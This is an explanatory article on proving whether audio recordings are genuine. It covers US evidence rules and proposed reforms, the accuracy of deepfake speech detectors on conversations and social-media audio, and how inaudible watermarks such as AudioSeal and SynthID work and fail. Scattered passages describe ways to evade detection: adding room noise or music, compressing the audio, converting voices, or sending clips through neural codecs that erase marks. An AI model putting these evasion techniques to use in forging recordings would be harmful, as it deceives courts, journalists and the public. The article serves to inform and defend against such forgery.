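Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, US federal courts admit a recording if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party offering it says it is. The standard is low enough that a judge who thinks the recording is probably fake should still admit it if a reasonable juror could disagree. The jury then decides how much to trust it.

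In *United States v. McMillan* (1974), a federal appeals court listed seven things for the party offering a recording to show, including that the device worked, that the operator was competent, that nobody had added or deleted anything, and that someone had identified the speakers. Courts now mostly treat the list as guidance, and testimony from someone who took part in the conversation is often enough.

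Rule 901(b) gives examples of evidence that meets the standard. One is the opinion of a witness who recognises the voice. The witness need not be an expert or a close acquaintance, and can have heard the speaker at any time, as long as the circumstances connect the voice with the person.

Relying on a witness to recognise a voice made sense when a recording that sounded like someone was very likely to be that person, with impressionists as the rare exception. But listeners usually mistake a voice clone for the person it copies, as Barrington and colleagues found. A mother who testifies that she recognises her son's voice may be honest and correct about the resemblance, but she would have given the same testimony about a good clone. Recognition still helps to show whose voice the recording contains or copies, but it is now weak evidence that the person spoke.

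Another way to authenticate a call under the rules is to show that it went to a business's number and concerned matters the business normally handles by phone. If Sortor's clip came up in a federal trial, Amacher could also testify that he made the call and that the recording is accurate, which would probably be enough to authenticate it under Rule 901.

Even if a court accepted the recording as authentic, that would not prove Talarico was a patient. The employee's statement would be hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, partly because the other side can't question the speaker about how she knew. Talarico's lawyers could also use Rule 106, which lets a party introduce the rest of a recording when fairness requires the jury to consider it at the same time. The jury would then hear the employee say that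 she couldn't find his name. Many people who shared the clip did not distinguish between whether the call was genuine and whether its contents were true.

### Do courts need new rules?

Two proposals have dominated the American debate. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence rules drafted both, and neither is in force.

Proposed Rule 707 concerns evidence that everyone agrees a machine produced. If a party offers such evidence without an expert witness when one would normally be required, the evidence would have to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The party would need to show that the machine's output is based on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that someone applied those methods reliably to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The judiciary accepted public comments on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. The Supreme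 Court must send a new rule to Congress by 1 May for it to take effect that December, so on the normal timetable this one could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

Rule 707 wouldn't help a court decide whether to admit a suspicious recording, because the party offering the recording says a machine merely captured it. But the rule could apply to a detector's result for that recording. A lawyer who wanted to show the jury a "likely AI" screenshot, like those that circulated about the Talarico call, would have to establish that the detector works on that kind of audio.

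Draft Rule 901(c) would handle suspected fakes in two steps. First, a party claiming that generative AI fabricated an item would have to produce enough evidence, beyond a bare assertion, for a reasonable jury to agree. If the challenger succeeded, the party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A judge who thought there was a 40% chance that a recording was genuine might have to admit it under the present rule, but would exclude it under the draft. In 2025 the committee decided to hold the draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment, so that it would be ready if fakes became a serious problem in court.

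The case for adopting the draft procedure is that the present standard assumes convincing forgeries are rare or hard to make. A jury that has heard what sounds like a confession may find it hard to disregard, even after an expert explains how someone could have faked it. Under the draft, the judge would examine the evidence before the jury heard it. A written procedure would also make judges more consistent, and both sides would know what they have to prove.

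Opponents reply that courts have long dealt with forged letters, altered photographs and spliced tapes without a special rule for each. Judges can already order a party to hand over an original file, hear from experts, punish fraud, and exclude evidence whose potential to mislead substantially outweighs its value. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California state judge, Victoria Kolakowski, threw out the plaintiffs' case after concluding that they had submitted deepfake video of a witness, and she did so without a special deepfake rule. Federal courts had also seen few disputes of this kind when the committee set its draft aside, and a new rule takes about three years to adopt and may be out of date by then.

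A new rule could also increase the liar's dividend. If an accusation of AI fabrication triggers a separate hearing, a wealthy party might make one against every damaging recording to add cost and delay. The first step of the draft is meant to prevent this, but someone with less money who faces a good fake may be unable to pay for an expert and have nothing to offer except a sworn denial. If a denial is enough, the first step will stop very few false challenges, but if more is required, the rule may fail the people who most need it.

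Changing the rule on voice recognition seems better justified than creating a new procedure. The committee could say that a witness's recognition of a voice *may* be enough to authenticate a recording, depending on the circumstances, rather than that it is enough. A judge could then ask for a phone record, the original file or testimony from a participant when there is real reason for doubt, and still admit an undisputed voicemail without these. This small change wouldn't require anyone to prove how a fake was made.

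Louisiana also passed a law in 2025 that requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. This may catch a client's crude forgery early, when the lawyer asks for the original file and the client can't provide it. It will be less effective against a forger who has prepared a file, a phone and a plausible story.

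## Can software detect a synthetic conversation?

Detectors can catch most synthetic conversations in favourable conditions. In a 2026 test on two-speaker clips, one detector caught 82.5% of the fakes and passed 97.8% of the real conversations. But error rates rise sharply with newer generators and audio from social media. Even a fairly accurate detector will flag more real recordings than fake ones if few of the recordings it checks are fake.

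### From sound to score

Software that looks for a watermark has a deliberate signal to find, but a detector has only the side effects of speech generation. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, Simon King, a professor of speech processing at the University of Edinburgh, explains that all current detectors combine a feature extractor with a classifier. A typical one works as follows:

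1. The software divides the audio into short frames, often 20 milliseconds apart.
2. The feature extractor describes each frame as a list of numbers. Some extractors use formulas that engineers designed by hand, for example to measure the energy in each frequency band. Others use a neural network that has already learned general patterns of speech from a large collection of recordings.
3. The classifier, which has learned from labelled examples of genuine and synthetic speech, turns these numbers into a score.
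4. The software combines the scores from different parts of the clip, often by averaging them.
5. If the result is above a chosen threshold, the software flags the clip as synthetic.

Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate, the share of synthetic clips that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, the share of genuine clips that it wrongly flags. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of synthetic clips missed equals the share of genuine clips wrongly flagged. An equal error rate of 0% is perfect, and 50% is no better than chance.

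Detectors mostly pick up tiny flaws in the sound wave, not unnatural conversation. In an experiment King describes, researchers passed genuine recordings through several neural audio codecs, programs that compress and reconstruct speech, and trained a detector to recognise the results. The detector also caught speech from an unfamiliar text-to-speech model that used a codec, so it must have learned to detect traces of the codec. Internet calls can use neural codecs too, so a genuine leaked call might contain similar traces.

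Some detectors have learned accidental features of their training data. In two widely used collections, the genuine clips had longer silences at the beginning and end than the fakes. A forger can exploit a detector's reliance on such features by adding noise, or by replacing perfectly silent gaps with the faint sound of an empty room. King also cites evidence that some detectors trained on a generator's output fail after trivial changes to that generator, such as a different random seed.

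### Why conversations are harder

Most detectors are trained on short clips of one speaker each, and they may partly learn to recognize the speaker. Dao, Matrouf and Evans (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection*, trained a detector to ignore the speaker's identity, and its average equal error rate fell by 17%. In a conversation the speakers alternate, and perhaps only one voice is synthetic. An analyst can separate the speakers and test each one, but this is difficult when they talk over each other.

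Background noise also hides the flaws that detectors rely on. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), noise raised one detector's equal error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%. Training with noisy examples cut the rate to 2.55%, so developers can reduce this problem if they anticipate the kind of noise. The effect of emotion is less well studied, even though many supposed leaks are quarrels. Most research has used neutral, read speech, and *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) found no systematic test of detectors on emotional fakes from newer models.

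A few synthetic seconds in a long genuine call are especially easy to miss because the genuine speech dilutes the evidence, as *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech* explains. Suppose a detector gives genuine speech a score of 0.05 and synthetic speech 0.95, and a one-minute call contains three synthetic seconds. The average score is:

(57 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.95) ÷ 60 = 0.095

This is far below a threshold of 0.5, although the detector scored every second correctly.

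The software could instead flag a call if any part of it scores highly, but then false alarms accumulate. A ten-minute call contains 150 four-second pieces. If the detector wrongly flags 2.2% of genuine pieces, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one piece in 96% of genuine calls. In practice mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but longer calls would still produce more false alarms.

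### A test on two-speaker conversations

Ahmed and colleagues, who proposed the taxonomy of full and partial fabrication, also built a dataset, MsCADD, to test detectors on conversations. It has 1,148 real clips and 1,682 synthetic ones, each with two speakers and lasting 10 to 22 seconds. The real clips come from the English Conversation Corpus, which contains 24 hours of speech from 66 YouTube videos. The synthetic clips use dialogues from the same corpus as scripts.

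The team made 573 of the fakes with VITS, an older text-to-speech model, using five voices. They generated each turn separately and joined the turns with pauses of about half a second. The other 1,109 came from Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style discussions and adds details such as laughter. The NotebookLM fakes all used the same two voices, one male and one female.

Ahmed and colleagues used 80% of the clips for training and 20% for testing. They compared three detectors:

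- LFCC-LCNN uses hand-designed measurements of the sound's frequencies and a small neural network.
- RawNet2 learns its own features directly from the sound wave.
- Wav2Vec 2.0 is a network that learned general patterns of speech from a large collection of recordings. The team used a public version that someone had already adapted to detect fakes.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real clips passed | Printed accuracy | Accuracy implied by the rates |
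|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFCC-LCNN | 92.8% | 53.4% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| RawNet2 | 84.3% | 97.4% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 82.5% | 97.8% | 0.89 | 0.89 |

LFCC-LCNN caught the most fakes but wrongly flagged nearly half of the real conversations, so it would be of little practical use. Its printed accuracy also doesn't fit its other results. With this mix of clips, the two rates imply:

(0.928 × 1,682 + 0.534 × 1,148) ÷ 2,830 = 0.77

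The F1 score combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct. The printed score is 0.65, but the rates imply about 0.83. No other mix of real and fake clips would produce both printed figures. These figures may come from a different threshold, or the paper may contain a mistake.

The results for RawNet2 and Wav2Vec 2.0 are consistent and fairly good, but the fakes lack variety. Two-thirds of them use the same two NotebookLM voices, which appear in both the training and test clips. A detector trained on this data could do well by recognising those voices. This concern applies less to Wav2Vec 2.0, which had already been adapted elsewhere.

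Ahmed and colleagues didn't report separate results for the two generators, so Wav2Vec 2.0's 82.5% could mean that it detected every NotebookLM fake and only about half of the VITS ones, or every VITS fake and about 73% of the NotebookLM ones. The second possibility would be more worrying because NotebookLM's conversations are closer to what current models produce.

The real clips had passed through YouTube and the fakes had not, so a detector might partly be recognising YouTube's compression. The dataset also contains no partial fabrications, and the clips are too short to show how well a detector would work on a ten-minute call.

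### When most recordings are genuine

Suppose someone uses Wav2Vec 2.0 to check 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are fake, and it performs as well as it did on MsCADD:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Genuine | 218 | 9,682 | 9,900 |

Only 83 of the 301 flagged conversations are fake. The detector wrongly flags just 2.2% of genuine conversations, but genuine conversations outnumber fakes 99 to 1. A platform that automatically removed every flagged recording would mostly remove genuine ones. The detector could still help choose which recordings a person should check, since it narrows 10,000 down to about 300 and keeps most of the fakes.

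The test set had only about 230 real clips, so the 2.2% rate comes from about five mistakes. Because of sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 5%. About 54% of flagged conversations would be fake if the rate were 0.7%, but only 14% if it were 5%.

The share of fakes among the recordings matters even more. If half were fake, about 97% of flagged conversations would be fake. A fact-checker who receives only suspicious recordings is closer to this situation, although nobody knows the real share of fakes there either.

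### Finding the altered words

When only part of a recording is fake, it helps to know which words someone replaced. *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset built for this purpose. The researchers took genuine and synthetic clips of the same speaker, matched their volume, and swapped segments of similar length between them. Software then searched for the smoothest place to join each segment. The test set has 7,355 genuine clips and 63,882 partly fake ones, lasting about 3.4 seconds on average.

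A detector trained only on wholly synthetic clips had an equal error rate of 0.83% on such clips but 14.19% on partly fake ones. Training on partly fake clips reduced the error rate on them to 0.49%. Locating the synthetic speech within a clip was harder, with an error rate of 5.19% when the detector judged 0.64-second pieces and 12.84% when it judged 0.02-second pieces.

The swaps ignored meaning, so the clips don't contain plausible forged sentences. The detector also made more mistakes on short synthetic pieces without a join, which suggests it partly relied on the joins. Newer editing tools may leave less obvious joins.

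A detector that relies on joins can also raise false alarms, because broadcasters routinely cut pauses and repetitions from genuine interviews. Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, trained a detector to tolerate joins between pieces of genuine speech. It raised fewer false alarms but missed more synthetic speech at one of the two threshold settings they tested. No setting would help it detect the Crass tape as a fake, because the tape contains no synthetic speech.

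Many tools label each 20-millisecond frame as genuine or synthetic. *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead predicts the start and end time of each synthetic passage. On PartialSpoof, the method found about 95% of the passages and placed their boundaries within 10 milliseconds on average. Its equal error rate was 5%.

On LlamaPartialSpoof, a dataset of newer fakes that the methods had not been trained on, all the methods compared had equal error rates between 24% and 45%. After extra training on examples from that dataset, the best version of the proposed method had an error rate of 1.31%. Current methods can therefore locate altered words very accurately if they have been trained on similar fakes, but an investigator rarely knows which tool a forger used.

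The best threshold also varies between datasets. Luong, Rimon and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Localization of Partially Fake Speech*, tested an earlier method whose scores usually fell between 0 and 1. The threshold that balanced its two kinds of mistake was 0.09 on PartialSpoof, 0.88 on LlamaPartialSpoof and 0.97 on a Chinese dataset. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the method caught 99% of the synthetic frames in the Chinese dataset, but only about a quarter of the frames it flagged were synthetic. An equal error rate hides this problem because researchers calculate it with the best-balanced threshold for each dataset, and nobody can know that threshold in advance for a leaked recording.

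In tests on *SPADE* (2026), a dataset of partial fakes in 12 languages, detectors performed much better on languages missing from their training data than on speech generators missing from it. Training on several languages also helped. A system trained on five other languages had an error rate of 8.85% on Japanese, compared with 12% to 29% for systems trained on just one of the five.

### From older benchmarks to current audio

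The ASVspoof challenges, which began as a way to protect voice-login systems, have supplied much of the data that researchers use to train and compare detectors. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 edition, which used recordings from many more speakers and places than before and added adversarial attacks, meaning fakes altered specifically to fool detectors. The main evaluation set has 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 fakes, according to *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026). The adversarial attacks badly affected the organisers' own detectors, but the detectors entered by competing teams did substantially better.

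Success on such benchmarks didn't carry over to fakes that people were sharing. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages, mostly from material that journalists and social media users had found suspicious. They measured AUC, the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random genuine clip. RawNet2's AUC was 0.99 on its original test data but 0.53 on the new collection, barely better than guessing. AUC fell by an average of 48% across the three open detectors they tested.

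The best of eight commercial audio detectors was 89% accurate. That figure may be slightly too high, because the labellers used commercial detectors to help decide some difficult cases. Extra training on part of the collection raised the open detectors' accuracy to between 82% and 86%, but background music, which a forger can easily add, still reduced it by about 18 percentage points.

Tests published in 2026 show similar problems with newer generators. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten systems, including VibeVoice. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29%, and four had rates of 47% or more. At a 29% error rate, the best detector would flag about 71 fakes and 2,869 genuine recordings among the 10,000 conversations in the earlier example, so only 2.4% of those flagged would be fake.

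The hardest system to detect was Seed-VC, which changes the voice in an existing recording into someone else's. No detector had an equal error rate below 41% on it. This could matter for conversations because two actors could perform a script with natural timing and interruptions, then convert their voices.

Sharma and Wang also found that MP3 compression raised the best detector's equal error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%, while adding white noise lowered it to 17.4%. However, they processed only the synthetic clips, so the detector may have used the added noise to identify them. The MP3 result is still worrying, but a fairer test would compress both genuine and synthetic clips, as happens when people share them through the same app.

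In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested eleven detectors on clips of 180 public figures in 14 languages, collected from seven social media platforms. The detectors had equal error rates of 40% to 50%, including one that had scored 0.15% on the ASVspoof data from 2019. Training the same kind of detector on ASVspoof 5 gave an error rate of 43%. The best training set, made from recordings of celebrities in less controlled conditions, reduced it to 28%.

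Error rates varied greatly between languages, and the detectors ranked differently from one language to another. One detector had an error rate of 1% on Hebrew and 80% on French, while another had 45% on Hebrew and 16% on French. Some languages had few clips, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but they show why an average across languages is a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a particular recording.

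These tests mostly used open detectors, and commercial products may do considerably better. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a technical report on a commercial detector, points to two public leaderboards where proprietary systems far outperform open models trained on the 2019 data. The vendor has an interest in this comparison, but commercial tools also did better on the 2024 collection. However, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes that also found a gap between benchmark results and real performance. None of these tests on newer generators or social media audio focused on conversations, so how well detectors identify two-speaker fakes from current models is still largely unknown.

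### What a score can support

For a journalist, a high detector score is a good reason to investigate a recording, but not enough to call it fake. Chandra and colleagues' labellers first looked for the original source and checked whether it was trustworthy. When that didn't settle the question, they still didn't rely on audio detectors alone. Journalists who publish a score should name the tool and say what kind of file they tested, because a compressed copy may score differently from the original.

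Journalists should not present a detector's score as the probability that a recording is fake. The scale can be arbitrary; the threshold for the LFCC-LCNN detector on the MsCADD dataset, for example, was −15.82. Even a score shown as "90% AI" may not mean that nine in ten such recordings are synthetic. To estimate that proportion, a journalist would need the detector's error rates on similar audio and an estimate of how likely the recording was to be fake before the test.

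Suppose the other evidence makes a fake and a genuine recording equally likely. With Wav2Vec 2.0's rates on MsCADD, a flag would raise the probability of a fake to 97%. With the best detector's rates on the newer generators, a flag would raise it to only 71%. A recording that passed would still have a 15% chance of being fake in the first case and 29% in the second, so passing can't authenticate a recording.

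Forensic analysis can also be too slow. According to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), Hany Farid remains confident in his own analysis, but each investigation takes time. He said that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over", because by then the public may have accepted a fake as real. An automatic score is much faster, so it is tempting to publish one before checking it.

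In court, an expert should show how often the detector is wrong on recordings with similar language, noise and compression, and that nobody adjusted the threshold to get the desired answer. The expert should also explain what the result is based on, which is still difficult. King notes that work on explaining detectors' decisions has mostly tried to identify the generator or the original speaker, and those answers can also be wrong.

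A tool that marks the suspected words may be more useful to a court than one that gives a single score for the whole recording. If it marks "go ahead", for example, an examiner can compare that passage with the original file or another recording of the conversation. But even a correct finding that the words are synthetic wouldn't show who inserted them or what the speaker actually said.

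## What can an inaudible watermark prove?

A readable watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's AI generated or edited at least part of a recording. Finding no watermark proves very little, because many speech models add none and the available tools read only a few companies' marks. A watermark also can't show who presented the audio as real.

### How AudioSeal marks speech

AudioSeal is a watermarking system from Meta that other researchers often use for comparison. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*. It has two neural networks, a generator that adds the mark and a detector that looks for it. The generator doesn't produce any speech itself. Meta trained the two networks together on about 4,500 hours of recordings, repeating these steps 600,000 times:

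1. The generator receives one second of speech, stored as 16,000 numbers called samples, and produces a faint signal of the same length. Adding the signal to the speech gives the marked version.
2. The training software removes the mark from some short stretches, for example by restoring the original speech or inserting silence.
3. It then edits the audio in ways that are common online, such as filtering it, adding noise or changing its speed. It uses the edits that cause the most detection errors more often.
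4. The detector gives every sample a score from 0 to 1 for the presence of the mark.
5. The software calculates a loss, a number that measures how badly the networks did, and adjusts both networks to reduce it.

One part of the training loss depends on the detector's mistakes. If a sample is marked and the detector gives it a score of p, this part is −log(p), so a score of 0.9 adds only about 0.1, while a score of 0.1 adds 2.3. Another part increases as the mark becomes easier to hear. A louder mark would survive more editing, so training has to balance durability against inaudibility.

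The compromise relies on auditory masking, in which a louder sound hides a fainter one of the same pitch at the same moment. The software splits the speech and the mark into short windows and frequency bands, compares their loudness in each, and penalises the mark most where it stands out, so the mark gets louder and quieter with the speech.

Listeners rated the quality of AudioSeal's watermarked speech at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for the originals. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) later had 26 people compare watermarked and original clips. On a scale from −3 to 3, AudioSeal's clips averaged 0.14 below the originals, a difference that could easily be chance.

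A deliberate mark avoids one of the main weaknesses of ordinary detectors, which can mistake traces of processing for traces of speech generation. San Roman and colleagues compared AudioSeal with a detector trained to recognise speech from Voicebox, a Meta speech model. Both distinguished Voicebox clips from untouched recordings without error. The team then rebuilt the genuine recordings with a vocoder, software that produces a sound wave from a description of the sound. In the hardest version of this test, the ordinary detector wrongly flagged 19% of genuine clips and missed 32% of synthetic ones. AudioSeal still made no mistakes, but it had an advantage because the team had marked every synthetic clip.

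### What a matching message means

AudioSeal can also carry a message of 16 bits (zeros and ones), which a company could use to identify a version of its model or a customer's account. There are 2^16 = 65,536 possible messages, so if the software read random bits from an unmarked clip, they would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching a particular message.

That figure applies only if the investigator chose the message in advance. Suppose a company has given 10,000 accounts a message each and checks a clip against all of them. The chance that random bits match one of the accounts is:

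10,000 ÷ 65,536 = 15%

Allowing for errors also makes false matches more likely. Compression can change a few bits, so software often accepts a close match. For one version of AudioSeal, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) required at least 14 of the 16 bits to be correct in *AudioMarkBench*, an early comparison of watermarking systems. There is one way to get all 16 right, 16 ways to get 15 right and 120 ways to get 14 right. The chance of a false match with one message is then:

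(1 + 16 + 120) ÷ 65,536 = 0.21%, or about 1 in 478

Real detection software doesn't produce perfectly random bits from unmarked speech, so a company also needs to measure the software's false positive rate on genuine recordings. AudioSeal reduces the problem by scoring the presence of a mark separately and reading the message only if that score is high enough.

AudioSeal is much better at finding a mark than at identifying its source. In a test with edited clips and 10,000 possible model versions, it found the mark and identified the right version for 56% of clips. Of the clips in which it found a mark, it attributed 12% to the wrong version. A newer system, DeltaMark, has a similar gap. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that after one type of compression, DeltaMark detected 96.5% of marked clips but recovered the complete message from only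 56.5%.

Some developers want watermarks to identify individual customers. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026) describes Thrive, a system that gives each registered user a different mark. A correct match would show which account requested the audio, but someone other than the account holder might have used it, and the person who later shared the clip as real might not know either of them. San Roman and colleagues warn that governments and companies could also use watermarks to track dissidents and whistleblowers.

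*Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026), which presents another watermark for synthetic audio, suggests that a very low p-value might be enough for a court to dismiss fabricated evidence. The p-value is the chance that unmarked audio would match the watermark at least as well as the recording does. A tiny p-value is good evidence that the file contains the mark, but it doesn't show that the conversation never happened, because a real call edited with an AI tool could also carry a mark. The court would still need to know which parts were marked and what the tool had done to them.

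### A few synthetic seconds in a real call

Suppose a 60-second recording of a genuine call contains six synthetic seconds, all of them marked. Even if the detector works perfectly, giving marked samples a score of 1 and the rest 0, the average score is only:

(6 × 1 + 54 × 0) ÷ 60 = 0.1

AudioSeal's default threshold for a whole clip is 0.5, so it would report no watermark unless marked speech filled more than half the call. Ordinary detectors have the same problem with partial fabrications, but AudioSeal also scores each sample separately. Applying the 0.5 threshold to those scores would flag exactly the six synthetic seconds.

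San Roman and colleagues tested this on ten-second clips. When one second was marked, AudioSeal scored 0.99 out of 1 for overlap between the part it flagged and the part that was marked. WavMark, an earlier system that reads marks in one-second blocks, scored 0.35. AudioSeal's precision could be very useful when only a few words in a recording are synthetic, such as "go ahead" in a business call.

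Google's tools report locations too, but less precisely. In Google's example, its Gemini app finds a mark "within the audio between 10-20 secs", during which someone could say 25 words. *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a Google help page for Gemini, says that a mark found in one portion of a video may not fill the whole portion, and that small edits may not carry a detectable mark.

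Local scores can help with conversations in particular. If the mark appears whenever one person speaks and disappears whenever the other does, that suggests someone added one synthetic voice to genuine speech. The pattern is harder to interpret when both people talk at once, because the detector can't tell which voice carried the mark. An unmarked voice isn't necessarily real, though, because a forger might generate the two voices with different services, only one of which adds a mark.

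### SynthID and newer systems

Google's SynthID is probably the most important audio watermark in practice, because several large companies use it. Google had marked the equivalent of 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. AudioSeal adds its signal directly to the sound wave. According to Google DeepMind, SynthID instead converts the wave into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time, adds the mark, and converts the result back into sound.

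ElevenLabs adopted SynthID in June 2026, as Sood (2026) reported in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*. In the company's announcement, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher writes that the marks survive trimming, compression and speed changes, and that nobody can copy them onto audio from elsewhere. Fletcher also reports a high detection rate and a low false positive rate in the company's tests, but gives no figures.

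Google hasn't published accuracy rates for its audio watermark either. Its technical paper, *SynthID-Image* (2025), covers images but says that its conclusions about deployment and threats also apply to audio. Rijo reports that a version of the image watermark had a true positive rate of 99.72% after the most damaging edits tested, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Image edits such as cropping and recolouring are very different from phone compression, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the audio watermark survives. Outsiders know much more about AudioSeal's weaknesses because they can test it themselves, but that doesn't mean SynthID has fewer.

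Both systems can mark a finished sound wave. Several newer ones add the mark earlier, while the model is generating the speech. Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) point out in *NeuMark-Native* that a user can skip a separate marking step. Their system instead adds the message to the numerical frames a speech model produces, before the decoder turns them into sound. *VocBulwark* (2026) puts the mark in the vocoder, because many kinds of speech system end with one.

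Watermarks trained together with the speech model also seem to survive more kinds of damage than marks added afterwards, according to Chen, Lee and colleagues' survey *Speaker Privacy and Security in the Big Data Era*. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), who developed one such system, report in *GAMW* that it read 16-bit messages more accurately than the best rival, by 9.2 percentage points after a single edit and 23.5 points after several edits combined.

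These systems don't fully prevent users from leaving out the watermark. NeuMark-Native keeps the original speech model unchanged and trains only the parts that add the watermark, so anyone who can download the original model can still generate unmarked speech. Built-in watermarks are more dependable when a company runs the model on its own computers than when users run an open-weights model such as VibeVoice, whose output is also supposed to carry a watermark.

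### What ordinary processing does to a mark

In AudioMarkBench, Liu and colleagues tested three watermarking systems, AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre, on 20,000 clips from each of two collections. On unedited audio, each system, with a suitable threshold, missed fewer than 1% of marked clips and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of unmarked ones. The marks also survived filtering, echo and changes of speed fairly well. But some types of compression, including Opus, which many internet calls use, removed most marks while leaving the speech sounding good. Some error rates also differed between male and female voices and between languages.

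A broader study, *SoK* by Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), reached a similar conclusion. It tested nine systems under 109 conditions, including playing the audio aloud and recording it again, and no system survived all of them.

Juvela's evaluation from November 2026 gives more recent figures. It used 1,000 clips of read speech, each no longer than ten seconds, and set the threshold so that 1% of unmarked clips would be flagged. The table shows how many marked clips each system caught. The last column is Juvela's own new system:

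| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Opus, 32 kbps | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Background noise | 99.9% | 98% | 89% |
| Simulated room echo | 82% | 100% | 25% |
| Four recent neural codecs | 1–2% | 0–2% | 63–84% |

AudioSeal and WavMark performed very well under ordinary compression and noise. Their success with Opus compression seems to contradict AudioMarkBench, but that earlier benchmark used a range of settings and may have included much heavier compression. The results somewhat overstate WavMark's robustness because the test assumed that the start of each one-second block was already known.

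The results for neural codecs are far worse. At a false positive rate of 1%, random guessing would also catch 1% of marked clips, so AudioSeal and WavMark did little or no better than chance. MP3 keeps a fairly close copy of the sound wave, whereas a neural codec stores a compact description of the speech and generates a new wave from it. That description can easily omit a signal too faint to hear. Someone could therefore accidentally destroy a mark by sending a clip through an app that uses a neural codec.

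Juvela's system did better because it had been trained with two of the four codecs. It still detected 63% and 77% of clips passed through the other two, so some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar codecs. However, it did worse than AudioSeal on everything else in the table, and it detected only 22% of marked clips after three neural codecs in a row. DeltaMark had a similar weakness. It handled one unfamiliar neural codec well but detected only 7% of clips after another, where AudioSeal and WavMark detected none.

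Results for the same system can also vary greatly between tests. San Roman and colleagues found that AudioSeal was 98% accurate with one widely used neural codec. With the same codec, Juvela found that it caught 99% of marked clips at one compression setting and 63% at a stronger one. *CRAW* (2026), which introduces a rival system, reports an F1 score of only 0.15 for AudioSeal at that stronger setting. San Roman and colleagues chose the best threshold for each type of edit, which an investigator with a single suspicious clip can't do. A claim that a watermark "survives compression" therefore means little without the codec, the setting and the false positive rate.

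The file behind a supposed leak may well have been made by playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it on a phone. Juvela's echo test imitates only part of this process, leaving out the effects of the loudspeaker, the microphone and any noise in the room. Wen and colleagues did test playback and re-recording, and concluded that existing watermarks fall short especially against such physical distortions.

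People can also remove marks deliberately or forge them on genuine audio, and both become easier the more an attacker knows about the system.

### Who can read a mark?

Someone checking a suspicious recording needs the right reader for each watermark it might contain. The main tools for audio are:

| Tool | Marks it can read | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Anyone who signs in |
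| Gemini app | Google only | Anyone who signs in, about ten audio files a day |
| ElevenLabs Audio Detector | ElevenLabs only | Anyone who signs in |
| AudioSeal | AudioSeal | Anyone who can run the software |

Google opened the SynthID Detector to the public in October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Before then, only selected testers could use it. Apple's marks are due to be added soon, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* by Simons (2026).

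Companies that use SynthID can't always read each other's marks. ElevenLabs says its detector won't find SynthID marks from Google, Nvidia or OpenAI, and its *Audio detector* documentation says no other platform can read ElevenLabs' marks. A journalist who uploads a voice cloned with ElevenLabs to Google's site may therefore get a negative result even if the mark is intact.

The ElevenLabs tool can also report a positive result without finding a watermark. If it finds none, it runs an ordinary detector and reports a positive result if that detector flags the clip. The company says the detector has 99% precision, meaning that 99% of its positive results are correct, and finds 80% of unmodified ElevenLabs clips. A positive result from the detector may be correct, but it is a statistical estimate. Anyone planning to publish a positive result should find out which method produced it.

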